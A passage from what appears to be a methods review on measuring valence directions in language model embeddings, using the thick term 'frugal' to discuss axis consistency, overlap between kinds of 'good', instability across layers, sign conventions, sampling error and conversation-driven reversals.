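This method also uses the mean difference, but it chooses sentences in a new way. "The advice was ___" could end in "good" or "bad", and because opposites share so many contexts, models often give them similar vectors. Lucy and colleagues therefore collected up to 1,000 sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective, and used BERT to estimate how likely its synonyms and antonyms were in the gap. They discarded sentences where the antonyms were more likely and kept the 100 where the synonyms were most likely. "She thanked him for his ___ advice" would work well for "good", since "bad" hardly fits.

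To check an axis, they left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the axis from the others, and measured whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. For one end of the axis, the consistency score is

C = (1/n) Σ_k cos(l_k, V₋ₖ)

where V₋ₖ is the axis built without l_k. The other end works the same way with the sign reversed. An axis counts as consistent if C is at least zero at both ends. They started with 723 axes.

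| Vectors used for the axis | Average C | Consistent axes |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static embeddings) | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, chosen sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, chosen sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

They standardised each entry, as Timkey and van Schijndel had suggested, using about 370,000 words of Wikipedia. With the chosen sentences, standardisation raised C from 0.101 to 0.133 and the number of consistent axes from 436 to 512. Without standardisation, BERT did no better than static embeddings.

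The check takes little effort, and anyone who learns a valence direction should run it. But C is an average, so an axis can pass even if one of its seed adjectives falls on the wrong side. It's better to report the result for each adjective, and to drop any that fall on the wrong side before looking at the scores for "frugal".

If we choose sentences that fit only one opposite, those for "good" will tend to have a favourable tone and those for "bad" an unfavourable one, because people thank each other for good advice, for example. The resulting direction partly separates pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, as Wolfe and Caliskan's may have done. A valence test should probably put "good" and "bad" into the same sentences instead, such as "The advice was ___", so that the tone cancels when we subtract the vectors. This may make the axes less consistent, but the loss seems tolerable, since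 standardised vectors from random sentences gave 468 consistent axes in the table, more than chosen sentences gave without standardising.

### "Person" and the word's own average

Lucy and colleagues also tested whether their axes could detect context alone. They took 3,015 sentences about 300 occupations from Wikipedia and replaced each occupation with "person", so that a sentence about mathematicians became one about a person who uses an extensive knowledge of mathematics. They then looked for the axes on which "person" scored highest in each group of occupations.

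Much the same axes ranked highest for every group. The vector depended more on the word "person" than on the sentence around it. Differences appeared only in comparisons between each group's scores and the usual score for "person" across occupations. For example, "person" was less close to "responsible" in sentences about sports than in other sentences, but it was still closer to "responsible" than to "irresponsible", so its polarity did not change.

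The same thing could easily happen with a thick term. We can write the score as

s(w,c) = a(w) + b(w,c)

where a(w) is the word's average over many ordinary sentences and b(w,c) is what this context changes. Suppose "frugal" averages +1.5 and the hospitality sentence lowers it by 0.8. The score is then +0.7, and someone who only counted flips would conclude that nothing had happened.

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, found larger shifts that also did not cross zero. They generated 4,096 phrases, each with twelve descriptions such as "young", "thin" and "affluent" before the word "person", and projected the vector for "person" in the top layer of GPT-Neo onto a valence direction. The average projection was about −0.42 for phrases that included "affluent" and −1.48 for those that included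 "destitute", a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The averages were negative for all 24 descriptions, including "smart" and "educated".

The average scores may all be negative because of how they were measured, so they don't show that GPT-Neo represents every kind of person as bad. The seed words for the direction appeared on their own, while "person" came at the end of a long string of adjectives, and that difference could have lowered all the scores. The scoring formula also measures from the origin of the vector space. If the zero point were instead −0.95, roughly the middle of the averages, "affluent" and "destitute" would have opposite signs.

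A word that usually scores near zero changes sign easily. Lucy and colleagues later replaced words for women in online forums with "person" or "people" and scored each occurrence on a scale from lovable to detestable, with detestable as positive. Among the most extreme examples, "people" scored 0.244 in a complaint about "those evil people" and −0.156 in a sentence about two little people who are absolutely amazing. The word "people" isn't evaluative, so the change of sign must come from the context. We therefore shouldn't rank thick terms by how often they flip. If "generous" usually scores +3 and "frugal" +0.5, the same shift of −1 flips only "frugal".

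Researchers should therefore report both the score measured from the fixed zero point and the shift from the word's own average. Like the word's score in a neutral sentence, this average is useful for measuring shifts but not for detecting flips. It doesn't require a perfectly neutral sentence, but it depends on which sentences are averaged.

They also need to know how much the average varies by chance. Following Lucy and colleagues, who drew 1,000 random samples for "person", they could draw 1,000 random sets of 20 ordinary sentences with "frugal" and count how many average as low as 20 hospitality sentences. This count is safer than the t-test Lucy and colleagues ran on their samples, because drawing more samples makes a t-test more sensitive even though the number of real sentences stays the same.

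### Correcting a direction with human ratings

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues learned their direction with a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups, in this case the usual 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. In GPT-Neo's top layer, scores along this direction correlated with human pleasantness ratings of 399 other words at 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a method based on cosine similarity. The classifier did not require removing large entries or principal components.

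The correlation is important evidence because separating the 50 seed words proves very little. In a space with many more dimensions than words, some direction will separate almost any two groups. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, found a similar problem with ratings. They fitted directions to human ratings of things like how dangerous animals are, then shuffled the ratings. The method fitted the meaningless shuffled ratings perfectly too.

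Their solution was to combine ratings with seed words. Let w_i be the vector of a rated word, y_i its rating, and d the direction from the seed words. The method looks for a direction f, and constants c and b, that make this as small as possible:

α Σ (w_i·f − c y_i − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(d, f))

The first part is small when scores along f match the ratings, and the second part is small when f stays close to d. The number α sets their relative weight. The best version also added the seed words, with extreme ratings, to the rated words.

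They tested each method by how often it put pairs of words in the same order as people did, where 0.5 is chance.

| Vectors | Seed words only | Ratings only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The combination helped most where the seed words had done badly. Accuracy rose by 27.3 percentage points in the worst fifth of cases and by only 1.7 in the best fifth. Seed words usually find valence easily, so the gain for valence might be small.

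For thick terms, the main advantage is that we could choose what the ratings measure. Erk and Apidianaki used ratings of words out of context and list this as a limitation. Ratings from a word list would make the direction more likely to track pleasantness, while ratings of whether a speaker uses a word to praise or criticise would make it more likely to track the evaluation conveyed. The fit would also provide a zero point. If zero on the rating scale means neither praise nor criticism, the predicted rating is neutral where w·f = b.

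The data used to fit the direction can't include ratings of "frugal", or a flip would show only that we had trained the direction to produce one. The fit should use different words from the test and, ideally, different contexts. Even then, a flip along the fitted direction would show that the model's vectors contain information about the word's polarity in context, which is a weaker claim than that the word flips along the model's main sentiment direction.

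### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

"Good" applies to deeds, meals and sentences, and people know these are different kinds of good. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish three kinds: moral, grammatical and economic (meaning price).

The study used 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. A second set combined the same actions with irrelevant objects at four price levels, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. An action's morality was therefore unrelated to the grammar or the price. People rated morality and grammar almost independently in the first set, with a correlation of only 0.05, but many models were much worse at separating the two.

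| Model | Its grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Its price ratings and moral ratings | Its price ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water, which contained a mistake, at 9.29. People rated them 8.22 and 4.95. The confusion was mostly one-way, since bad grammar and cheap objects had little effect on the models' moral ratings. Asking models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the confusion.

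Cho and colleagues also learned a direction for each kind of good by mean difference and projected the test sentences onto these directions. In layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical scores correlated at 0.75. The moral and price scores correlated at around 0.4 in layer 9 but at −0.80 in layer 17, so sentences about good deeds tended to score as more expensive in layer 9 and cheaper in layer 17. If a direction for one kind of good also tracks another kind, a change of sign between layers may be unrelated to the quality we meant to measure.

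The mixing also affected the model's answers. When they reversed the moral component of the vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. (Merely removing the component didn't work reliably, and they don't know why.)

The good results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cover only their answers, because outsiders can't inspect their vectors. Cho and colleagues did examine a separate OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. Its scores along the grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of morality and at only 0.14 with human ratings of grammar. Other models may work differently inside, but a model that answers correctly could still have vectors that mix different kinds of "good" in some layers.

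Good deeds are also more pleasant to read about than crimes, so pleasantness could have caused the confusion. To check, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things, such as a hot bath and a dead rat. In the 11 models that had mixed up morality and grammar, pleasantness had an average correlation of 0.18 with grammar ratings, compared with 0.37 for morality. For price, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen 2.5 7B its correlation with price ratings was 0.85, higher than for morality. Cho and colleagues conclude that the effect is specifically moral, which seems right for grammar but too strong for price. These checks also used the models' answers. The moral direction itself probably includes a good deal of pleasantness, because the examples behind it were acts of heroism and atrocities.

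### Some overlap is normal

We shouldn't expect different kinds of good to be completely separate in a model, because they aren't separate in people's minds. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, learned directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and beautiful–ugly, from two Llama models. They compared these with a survey in which Americans had rated 360 words on the same 32 scales. When people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the two directions in the model tended to be close. Three components explained more than 45% of the variation among the directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been perpendicular, any three components would have explained about 9%.

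Removing the overlap may not be a good idea. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), an earlier study of static embeddings, reports that a transformation that makes directions more independent lowered the average correlation between the models' scores and human ratings by about 20%.

This is compatible with Cho and colleagues' results. Across ordinary words, good things are more often beautiful and pleasant than bad things, so a direction that mixes these qualities still ranks the words sensibly. The mixture causes errors when something has only some of these qualities, as in the sentences about crimes and watches. Criticising a college Master for a virtue is another such case.

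### Several directions for "frugal"

The Master's critics don't think frugality is wicked, so "frugal" might still score positive on a moral direction even if the model represents their criticism perfectly. The word could score low on a price direction in every sentence, because frugal people buy cheap things. Its score on a pleasantness direction may mostly reflect how pleasant the scene is. The invented scores below show a pattern that would be good evidence for a flip.

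| Direction | Example seed words | Debts sentence | Hospitality sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | good, excellent / bad, terrible | +1.5 | −1 |
| Moral | ethical, virtuous / unethical, wicked | +1 | +0.5 |
| Price | expensive, costly / cheap, inexpensive | −2 | −2 |
| Pleasantness | sunshine, vacation / funeral, toothache | −0.5 | +1 |

Only the general evaluation goes from praise to criticism. Pleasantness also changes sign, but in the opposite direction, so it can't explain the drop.

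A single score could be misleading here. Suppose that a supposedly general direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the one we want, and that the rest of it points along a perpendicular price direction. The score is then

0.9 × (evaluation) + 0.44 × (price)

If "frugal" has an evaluation of +0.5 and a price score of −2 in some sentence, the total is about −0.4. The word would appear to be a criticism because it is associated with cheap things.

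Reporting several directions also lets us estimate how much of a shift comes from overlap. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity ρ, a movement of Δ along one changes the score on the other by ρΔ. With ρ = 0.3, a drop of 1 along the price direction would explain a drop of only 0.3 in general evaluation. Researchers should report the shift both before and after subtracting the overlap, because some of the overlap may be a real part of how people evaluate things.

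The seed words for the general direction should be thin terms. The pleasant words that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used include "rainbow" and "diploma", which don't praise anyone, and "honest", "loyal" and "gentle", which are thick terms that a researcher might want to test. Thin terms should appear in sentences about many subjects, including deeds, meals, tools and arguments, so that features specific to one kind of good largely cancel out in the average.

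Checking a direction against unrelated qualities doesn't show which kind of good it tracks. Cho and colleagues confirmed that their directions didn't track the size of animals or the temperature of American states, but the directions still mixed up different kinds of good. A harder check would use sentences in which two kinds of good conflict, such as "The burglar's plan was good" and "The charity's plan was bad". If "bad" in the second sentence scores higher than "good" in the first, the direction tracks the morality of the people involved rather than the speaker's opinion of the plan.

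## How far the valence direction holds across layers, texts and conversations

A direction may track the speaker's opinion only in the layer and the kind of sentence it came from. Most of the recent evidence on the stability of such directions comes from studies of emotions, because several groups ran similar analyses on different models in 2026.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", with a character who felt that emotion. The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged its vectors in each layer, starting at the 50th token, where the emotion should be clear. Each emotion vector is a difference between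 averages:

u_e = (average over stories about emotion e) − (average over all 171 emotions)

To remove differences unrelated to emotion, they also took out the principal components that explained half of the variation among emotionally neutral texts.

About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the first principal component of the emotion vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions with human pleasantness ratings, position along this component correlated with the ratings at 0.81.

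Valence here means pleasantness, so the component doesn't necessarily track criticism, but it is useful for studying how a valence direction behaves.

The similarities among the emotion vectors stayed much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones, but the vectors' responses to text changed. In early layers, an emotion's vector responded about equally to the emotion word after "feeling" and after "not feeling". By the late layers, the response after "not feeling" had dropped to nearly zero. Stable similarities among vectors therefore don't guarantee that each vector responds to the same things in every layer.

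### Two smaller models with opposite profiles

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* repeats the analysis on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions without naming the emotion. The researchers ran both models on both sets of stories to find out which results depended on the model and which on the stories. They correlated the first principal component in each layer with human valence ratings from an earlier version of Mohammad's word list.

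The peak correlation was close to Claude's for all four combinations of model and stories, at 0.72 and 0.76 for Apertus-8B (32 layers) and 0.79 and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). But the peaks came at very different depths.

| Model and layer | Correlation, Apertus stories | Correlation, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, layer 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 19 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
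| Apertus-8B, layer 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Apertus-8B, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 12 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 13 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, layer 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Measuring valence two-thirds of the way through the model, as Anthropic did, works fairly well in Apertus-8B (layer 21) but yields almost nothing in Gemma-4-E4B (layer 28). Older Gemma models behave differently. Hollowell (2026, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*) followed Anthropic's method more closely, using the full 205,200 stories, and got a correlation of 0.72 two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B, although the model's static embeddings alone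 gave 0.48.

The fall from 0.83 to 0.14 in a single layer probably doesn't mean that Gemma-4-E4B stops representing valence. The first principal component is the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most, and that direction can change while the variance along valence stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors in layer 16 have a variance of 5 along valence and 4 along an unrelated dimension, such as how much action the stories contain. The first component is then valence. If the variance along action rises to 6 in layer 17, the first component becomes action, and its correlation with valence falls to about zero even though the variance along valence is still 5. The jump from 0.06 to 0.79 between layers 12 and 13 could be the reverse, with valence replacing another dimension as the first component.

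*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* largely avoids this problem by using ratings to combine several components. Its vectors came from Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated with the valence of the emotions at up to 0.89, at layer 4, and the combination reached 0.97. But the researchers fitted the combination to the same 27 valence ratings, so 0.97 is not a fair measure of how well it works on new data. For a test on "frugal", the correlation of 0.71 for single words, at layer 6, is more relevant.

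Both of those layers are in the first fifth of Llama 3.1-8B. The same part of Apertus-8B, a model of similar size, had almost no correlation with valence. The two studies used different texts, token positions and methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the models. But the layer that works in one study is a poor guide to which layer will work in another.

A high correlation is weaker evidence when it is based on few emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the first component and human valence across 21 sets of emotion vectors, with a range from 0.47 to 0.98. Each set had only six emotions, and a correlation over six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

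### The same arrangement in a different direction

In Gemma-4-E4B, the emotions kept much the same arrangement even where the correlation collapsed. The researchers measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X be an emotion's vector in one layer and each row of Y its vector in another, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Between any two layers of Gemma-4-E4B, it was at least 0.73.

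But CKA doesn't depend on the arrangement's orientation. Suppose "joy" is at (1, 0) and "grief" at (−1, 0) in one layer, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the next. CKA is 1, yet the first layer's valence direction, (1, 0), gives both words a score of zero in the second. If the words had swapped places instead, CKA would still be 1, and that direction would give both words the wrong sign.

The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between the valence directions of different layers. In Apertus-8B with its own stories, no two layers had an absolute similarity above 0.49, so their directions were at least 60 degrees apart. This was true even among the later layers, where the arrangement of emotions was stable and the correlation with valence was high. In Gemma-4-E4B with its own stories, the absolute similarity between neighbouring layers reached about 0.55.

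The valence direction may turn less than these numbers indicate. Each layer only adds to the existing vector, so a turn of 60 degrees from one layer to the next would be surprising, and the researchers suggest the directions in Apertus-8B could be noise. They had nine stories per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200. They also used the first principal component as the valence direction wherever its correlation with valence was statistically significant, and with about 171 emotions even a correlation of 0.17 is significant. Some comparisons therefore involve components that are only weakly correlated with valence.

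Tigges and colleagues had more success applying a sentiment direction from one layer of GPT-2 to later layers, at least for negated words. But this transfer isn't guaranteed, so researchers should learn v separately in each layer and compare the debts and hospitality sentences only within a layer.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found similar results on how emotions are arranged but did not test a valence direction. They trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. For each layer, they drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions from these distances, then rotated and scaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is). The fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

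Choi and Weber rotated each layer's map separately, so a map that turned upside down between two layers would fit the ratings equally well. Separate rotation is reasonable for testing whether the model organises emotions as people do, but a test for a polarity flip depends on which end of the map is positive. They also found that the arrangement was modestly curved, with neutral at the point of a V, but a flat map approximated it well, which is some support for using a straight valence direction.

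### Which end is positive?

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If the vectors vary most along v, then −v explains exactly as much variation. Replacing v with −v flips the sign of every score, as long as the zero point stays the same.

Software packages set a component's sign by different conventions, none of which depends on valence. According to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), Stata makes the sum of the component's entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and one of R's functions makes the first entry nonnegative.

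Matlab's rule can give opposite signs to nearly identical components. Suppose the component is (0.71, −0.70) in one layer and (0.70, −0.71) in the next. The rule keeps the first as it is but flips the second to (−0.70, 0.71), because its entry with the largest absolute value is negative. If "frugal" scores +1 in the first layer, it could score about −1 in the second.

Hollowell lists the sign convention among the steps that Anthropic's study did not specify. The 142 correlations in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* are all positive, presumably because the researchers chose the signs afterwards or dropped them. An arbitrary sign could also explain some of the negative similarities between layers.

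Researchers can set the sign using words of known valence. If "good" and "excellent" score lower on average than "bad" and "terrible", they should multiply v by −1. A direction computed as the mean of positive seed words minus the mean of negative ones already has the right sign. Either way, researchers should set the sign once per layer, in ordinary sentences, because setting it again for each test context would hide any real reversal of the axis.

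### Other texts and other speakers

The choice of texts can also change the quality of the direction, even when one measure shows little difference. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the two sets of stories gave nearly the same correlation with valence at layer 23 of Apertus-8B (0.72 and 0.75). But the stories by Gemma-4-E4B gave valence directions that were more consistent across layers in both models. They also gave a much clearer arousal component, with a peak correlation of 0.45 in Apertus-8B, compared with at most 0.21 for the other stories.

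Whose feelings the text expresses matters even more. Sofroniew and colleagues learned separate emotion vectors for the current speaker in a dialogue and for the other speaker. The emotions were arranged very similarly within each set, but the two sets were nearly perpendicular to each other. Replacing the human and the AI assistant with two generic characters gave the same pattern.

An opinion about a Master isn't an emotion, so this may not carry over to evaluation. But if it does, a direction learned from first-person reviews ("I thought this movie was excellent") could miss a criticism that the narrator attributes to someone else ("The fellows complained that the Master was frugal"). Using the same kind of speaker in the training and test sentences would be wise.

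Emotion vectors also respond to passages more than to individual words. Hollowell located where in ordinary documents each vector responded most strongly. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A direction learned by averaging over whole stories is therefore a poor choice for measuring a single word. It's better to learn v from vectors taken at adjectives in the same position as "frugal".

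The emotion studies also don't establish what the first component measures. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether such results show that models have states like pleasure and pain, and argues that the component could instead reflect value judgments or the feelings a model attributes to a character. Value judgments would suit a test on thick terms better than pleasantness would, since they are closer to praise and criticism.

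Williams also discusses a "functional welfare" direction, which other researchers found by training a model to move through a maze with good and bad tiles. Its cosine similarity with the emotion component was 0.12, so the two directions were about 83 degrees apart even though both seem to run from bad to good.

### When a small error changes the sign

Some disagreement between directions is just sampling error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, examined how much a learned direction depends on the examples used to learn it. They kept the concept examples fixed and varied the number N of random examples used for comparison. The variance of the direction fell roughly as 1/N in models of images, tables and text, including BERT, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many random examples. Taking the difference between the two groups'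 means gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computation.

A valence direction has sampled words at both ends, so both ends contribute error. Let T be the total variance of the seed vectors at each end, summed over all their entries. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative seeds, the variance of the mean difference is

T/n₊ + T/n₋

As an invented example, suppose T is 100 and the true difference between the two ends has length 5. With 25 seeds at each end, the error has variance 8 and a typical length of √8 ≈ 2.8. If the vector has thousands of entries and the error spreads over many of them, almost all of the error is perpendicular to the true direction. The learned direction is then off by about 30 degrees, since 2.8/5 ≈ tan 30°. With 100 seeds at each end, the angle falls to about 16 degrees. If only the negative list grows, the angle never falls below about 22 degrees, because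 the error from the 25 positive words remains.

Thirty degrees can be enough to change a sign. Suppose that in some sentence "frugal" has a true valence score of 0.3 and scores −0.8 on an unrelated dimension, such as formality. If the learned direction tilts 30 degrees toward that dimension, the measured score is

0.3 × cos 30° − 0.8 × sin 30° = 0.26 − 0.40 = −0.14

Mild praise now scores as mild criticism. The sign changes when the tilt exceeds about 21 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.3/0.8. At 16 degrees the score would still be about +0.07.

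*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* derives one valence direction from human ratings of emotions and another from the model's own ratings of the same emotions. The cosine similarity between the two is above 0.90 in every layer, which still allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees.

The example is a bad case because the whole tilt is toward one dimension on which the word has a large score. Random errors spread over many dimensions and partly cancel, so a systematic flaw in the seeds is a bigger problem. If all the negative seeds are slang, for instance, the direction tilts toward formality, and adding more seeds of the same kind won't correct it.

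Tilt affects the difference in score between two sentences less than it affects the sign of a single score. If the sentences are equally formal, formality's contribution cancels, and a true drop of 1 appears as a drop of 0.87.

Wenkmann and Garreau also found that larger samples don't necessarily stabilise a measure that only counts signs. Scores near zero keep changing sign however precisely researchers estimate the direction. Averaging over several independent runs helped more. For "frugal", researchers could learn v separately from each of 1,000 random selections of the seed words and report how often the score is negative in the hospitality sentence. A score that is negative in 60% of the runs is weak evidence of a flip, even if the full set of seeds gives −0.14.

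### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also fail because of what came earlier in the text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and recorded the model's vector at that word. They then used logistic regression to find a "factuality" direction that separated true answers from false ones when nothing came before the question.

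They measured how well the direction worked in other contexts with a margin:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here φ is the score along the direction, a_i⁺ is the true answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the false one. If the true answer to one question scores +2 and the false answer −3, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the true answer then scores −1 and the false answer +2, the question subtracts 3. Moving the zero point raises or lowers both scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that false answers now score higher than true ones on average.

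In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. One answer placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this exchange, the margin for new science questions was negative. An "ethics" direction, learned in the same way from questions about ethics, also reversed. Both results appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

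Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they learned a new factuality direction from examples with and without the opposite-day conversation. They tested it on two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

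The new direction still worked for generic questions. For questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin became negative. The model's answers changed too. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but was still 95.0% on generic questions.

Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect to a conversation the model had produced itself. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories caused much less change. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. The smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

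Comparing generic questions with topic-related ones helps show whether the direction failed or the change was specific to the topic. On opposite day, even unrelated science questions reversed, so the direction had failed. In the chakra conversation, generic questions stayed in order, so the direction still worked and the change was specific to the topic. A valence test needs the same comparison, with "frugal" in place of the topic-related question and words of undisputed valence in place of the generic ones.

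The effect of an intervention can also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues pushed the model's vectors along a direction that normally made it answer "yes" more often, but after the chakra conversation the same push made it answer "no" more often. Researchers who patch the vector for "frugal" to test whether the model uses the word's valence should first check that patching a word of undisputed valence has the expected effect in that context.

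### Labels that usually coincide

Opposite day is an extreme case of a common problem. If two qualities always coincide in the training examples, a direction learned from those examples may track either one, and we can find out which only from cases where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with the true answer to a question and the answer that a task requires. Some directions learned only from cases where the two answers agreed ranked the true answers almost perfectly backwards when the answers differed. Directions learned from both kinds of case ranked them correctly.

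Thick terms raise the same difficulty, because in ordinary sentences a word's usual valence nearly always matches what the speaker conveys by using it. A direction learned from such sentences could therefore track either. The two differ in the sentence about the Master's hospitality, where "frugal" is a criticism. If the score for "frugal" stays positive there, the model may still represent the criticism while v tracks only the usual valence. Training sentences in which other thick terms reverse polarity would separate the two, as long as "frugal" isn't one of those terms.

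Jayabahu's results also show why the direction should stay fixed across the sentences being compared. For one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly learned direction and one carried over from a reference version both classified the test cases perfectly when the two labels agreed. When the labels differed, the new direction scored 0.080 and the carried-over one scored 0.986 (0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards).

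### Checking the axis with anchor words

Researchers can run the check by replacing "frugal" with anchor words. Suppose that in a neutral sentence "kind" scores +2, "frugal" +1 and "vicious" −2, and that "frugal" falls to −1 in the hospitality sentence. The table gives four invented results for the anchors in the hospitality sentence, each with a different explanation.

| "Kind" | "Vicious" | "Frugal" | Likely explanation |
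|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | −1 | The change is specific to "frugal" |
| −2 | +2 | −1 | The axis has reversed |
| 0 | −4 | −1 | All the scores have dropped by 2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | The direction no longer separates good from bad |

The score for "frugal" is the same in all four rows, so it alone can't distinguish them. If "kind" and "vicious" also change sides, the axis has reversed, rather than the polarity of "frugal".

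We can make the comparison more precise by measuring where "frugal" lies between the anchors. Let K, V and F be the scores of "kind", "vicious" and "frugal" in the same context. The relative position is

p = [F − (K + V)/2] / [(K − V)/2]

This puts "kind" at +1 and "vicious" at −1. If a context changes every score from s to ks + t, where k stretches, shrinks or reverses the scale and t shifts all the scores equally, then t cancels and both the top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by k. The relative position therefore stays the same for any k other than zero.

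In the neutral sentence, p is +0.5. It stays at +0.5 in the second and third rows of the table, where the whole scale has reversed or moved. It becomes −0.5 in the first row, where the change is specific to "frugal". In the last row it is −10, which is meaningless because the anchors are almost in the same place, so researchers should always report the gap K − V alongside p.

*Don't Ask* (2026) reports a similar check on directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, which it learned in eight models and used to follow ten-turn conversations. To test whether the directions still worked after the first turn, it compared conversations in which the model was instructed to be at one extreme or the other. The directions still separated the extremes in all 32 combinations of model and quality, significantly in 31, though they had become slightly less sensitive for two of the four qualities.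 Directions can therefore still work after the context changes, and one sentence about a Master changes the context less than an opposite-day conversation does.

The check is still necessary in every layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in early layers the main truth-related direction sorts ordinary statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. By the middle layers, the main direction is one that works for both. Anchor words could reveal a similar reversal of valence in an early layer even if the valence direction is correct in later ones.

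The test should use several pairs of anchor words, none of which were used to find the valence direction. "Kind" and "vicious" are themselves thick terms, and a boxing coach may use "vicious" to praise a punch. If "vicious" scores as more positive than "kind", the direction may be faulty, or it may correctly reflect a speaker who admires viciousness. Human ratings of both words in the same sentence can distinguish these cases. Adding thin terms such as "good" and "bad" as anchors also helps.

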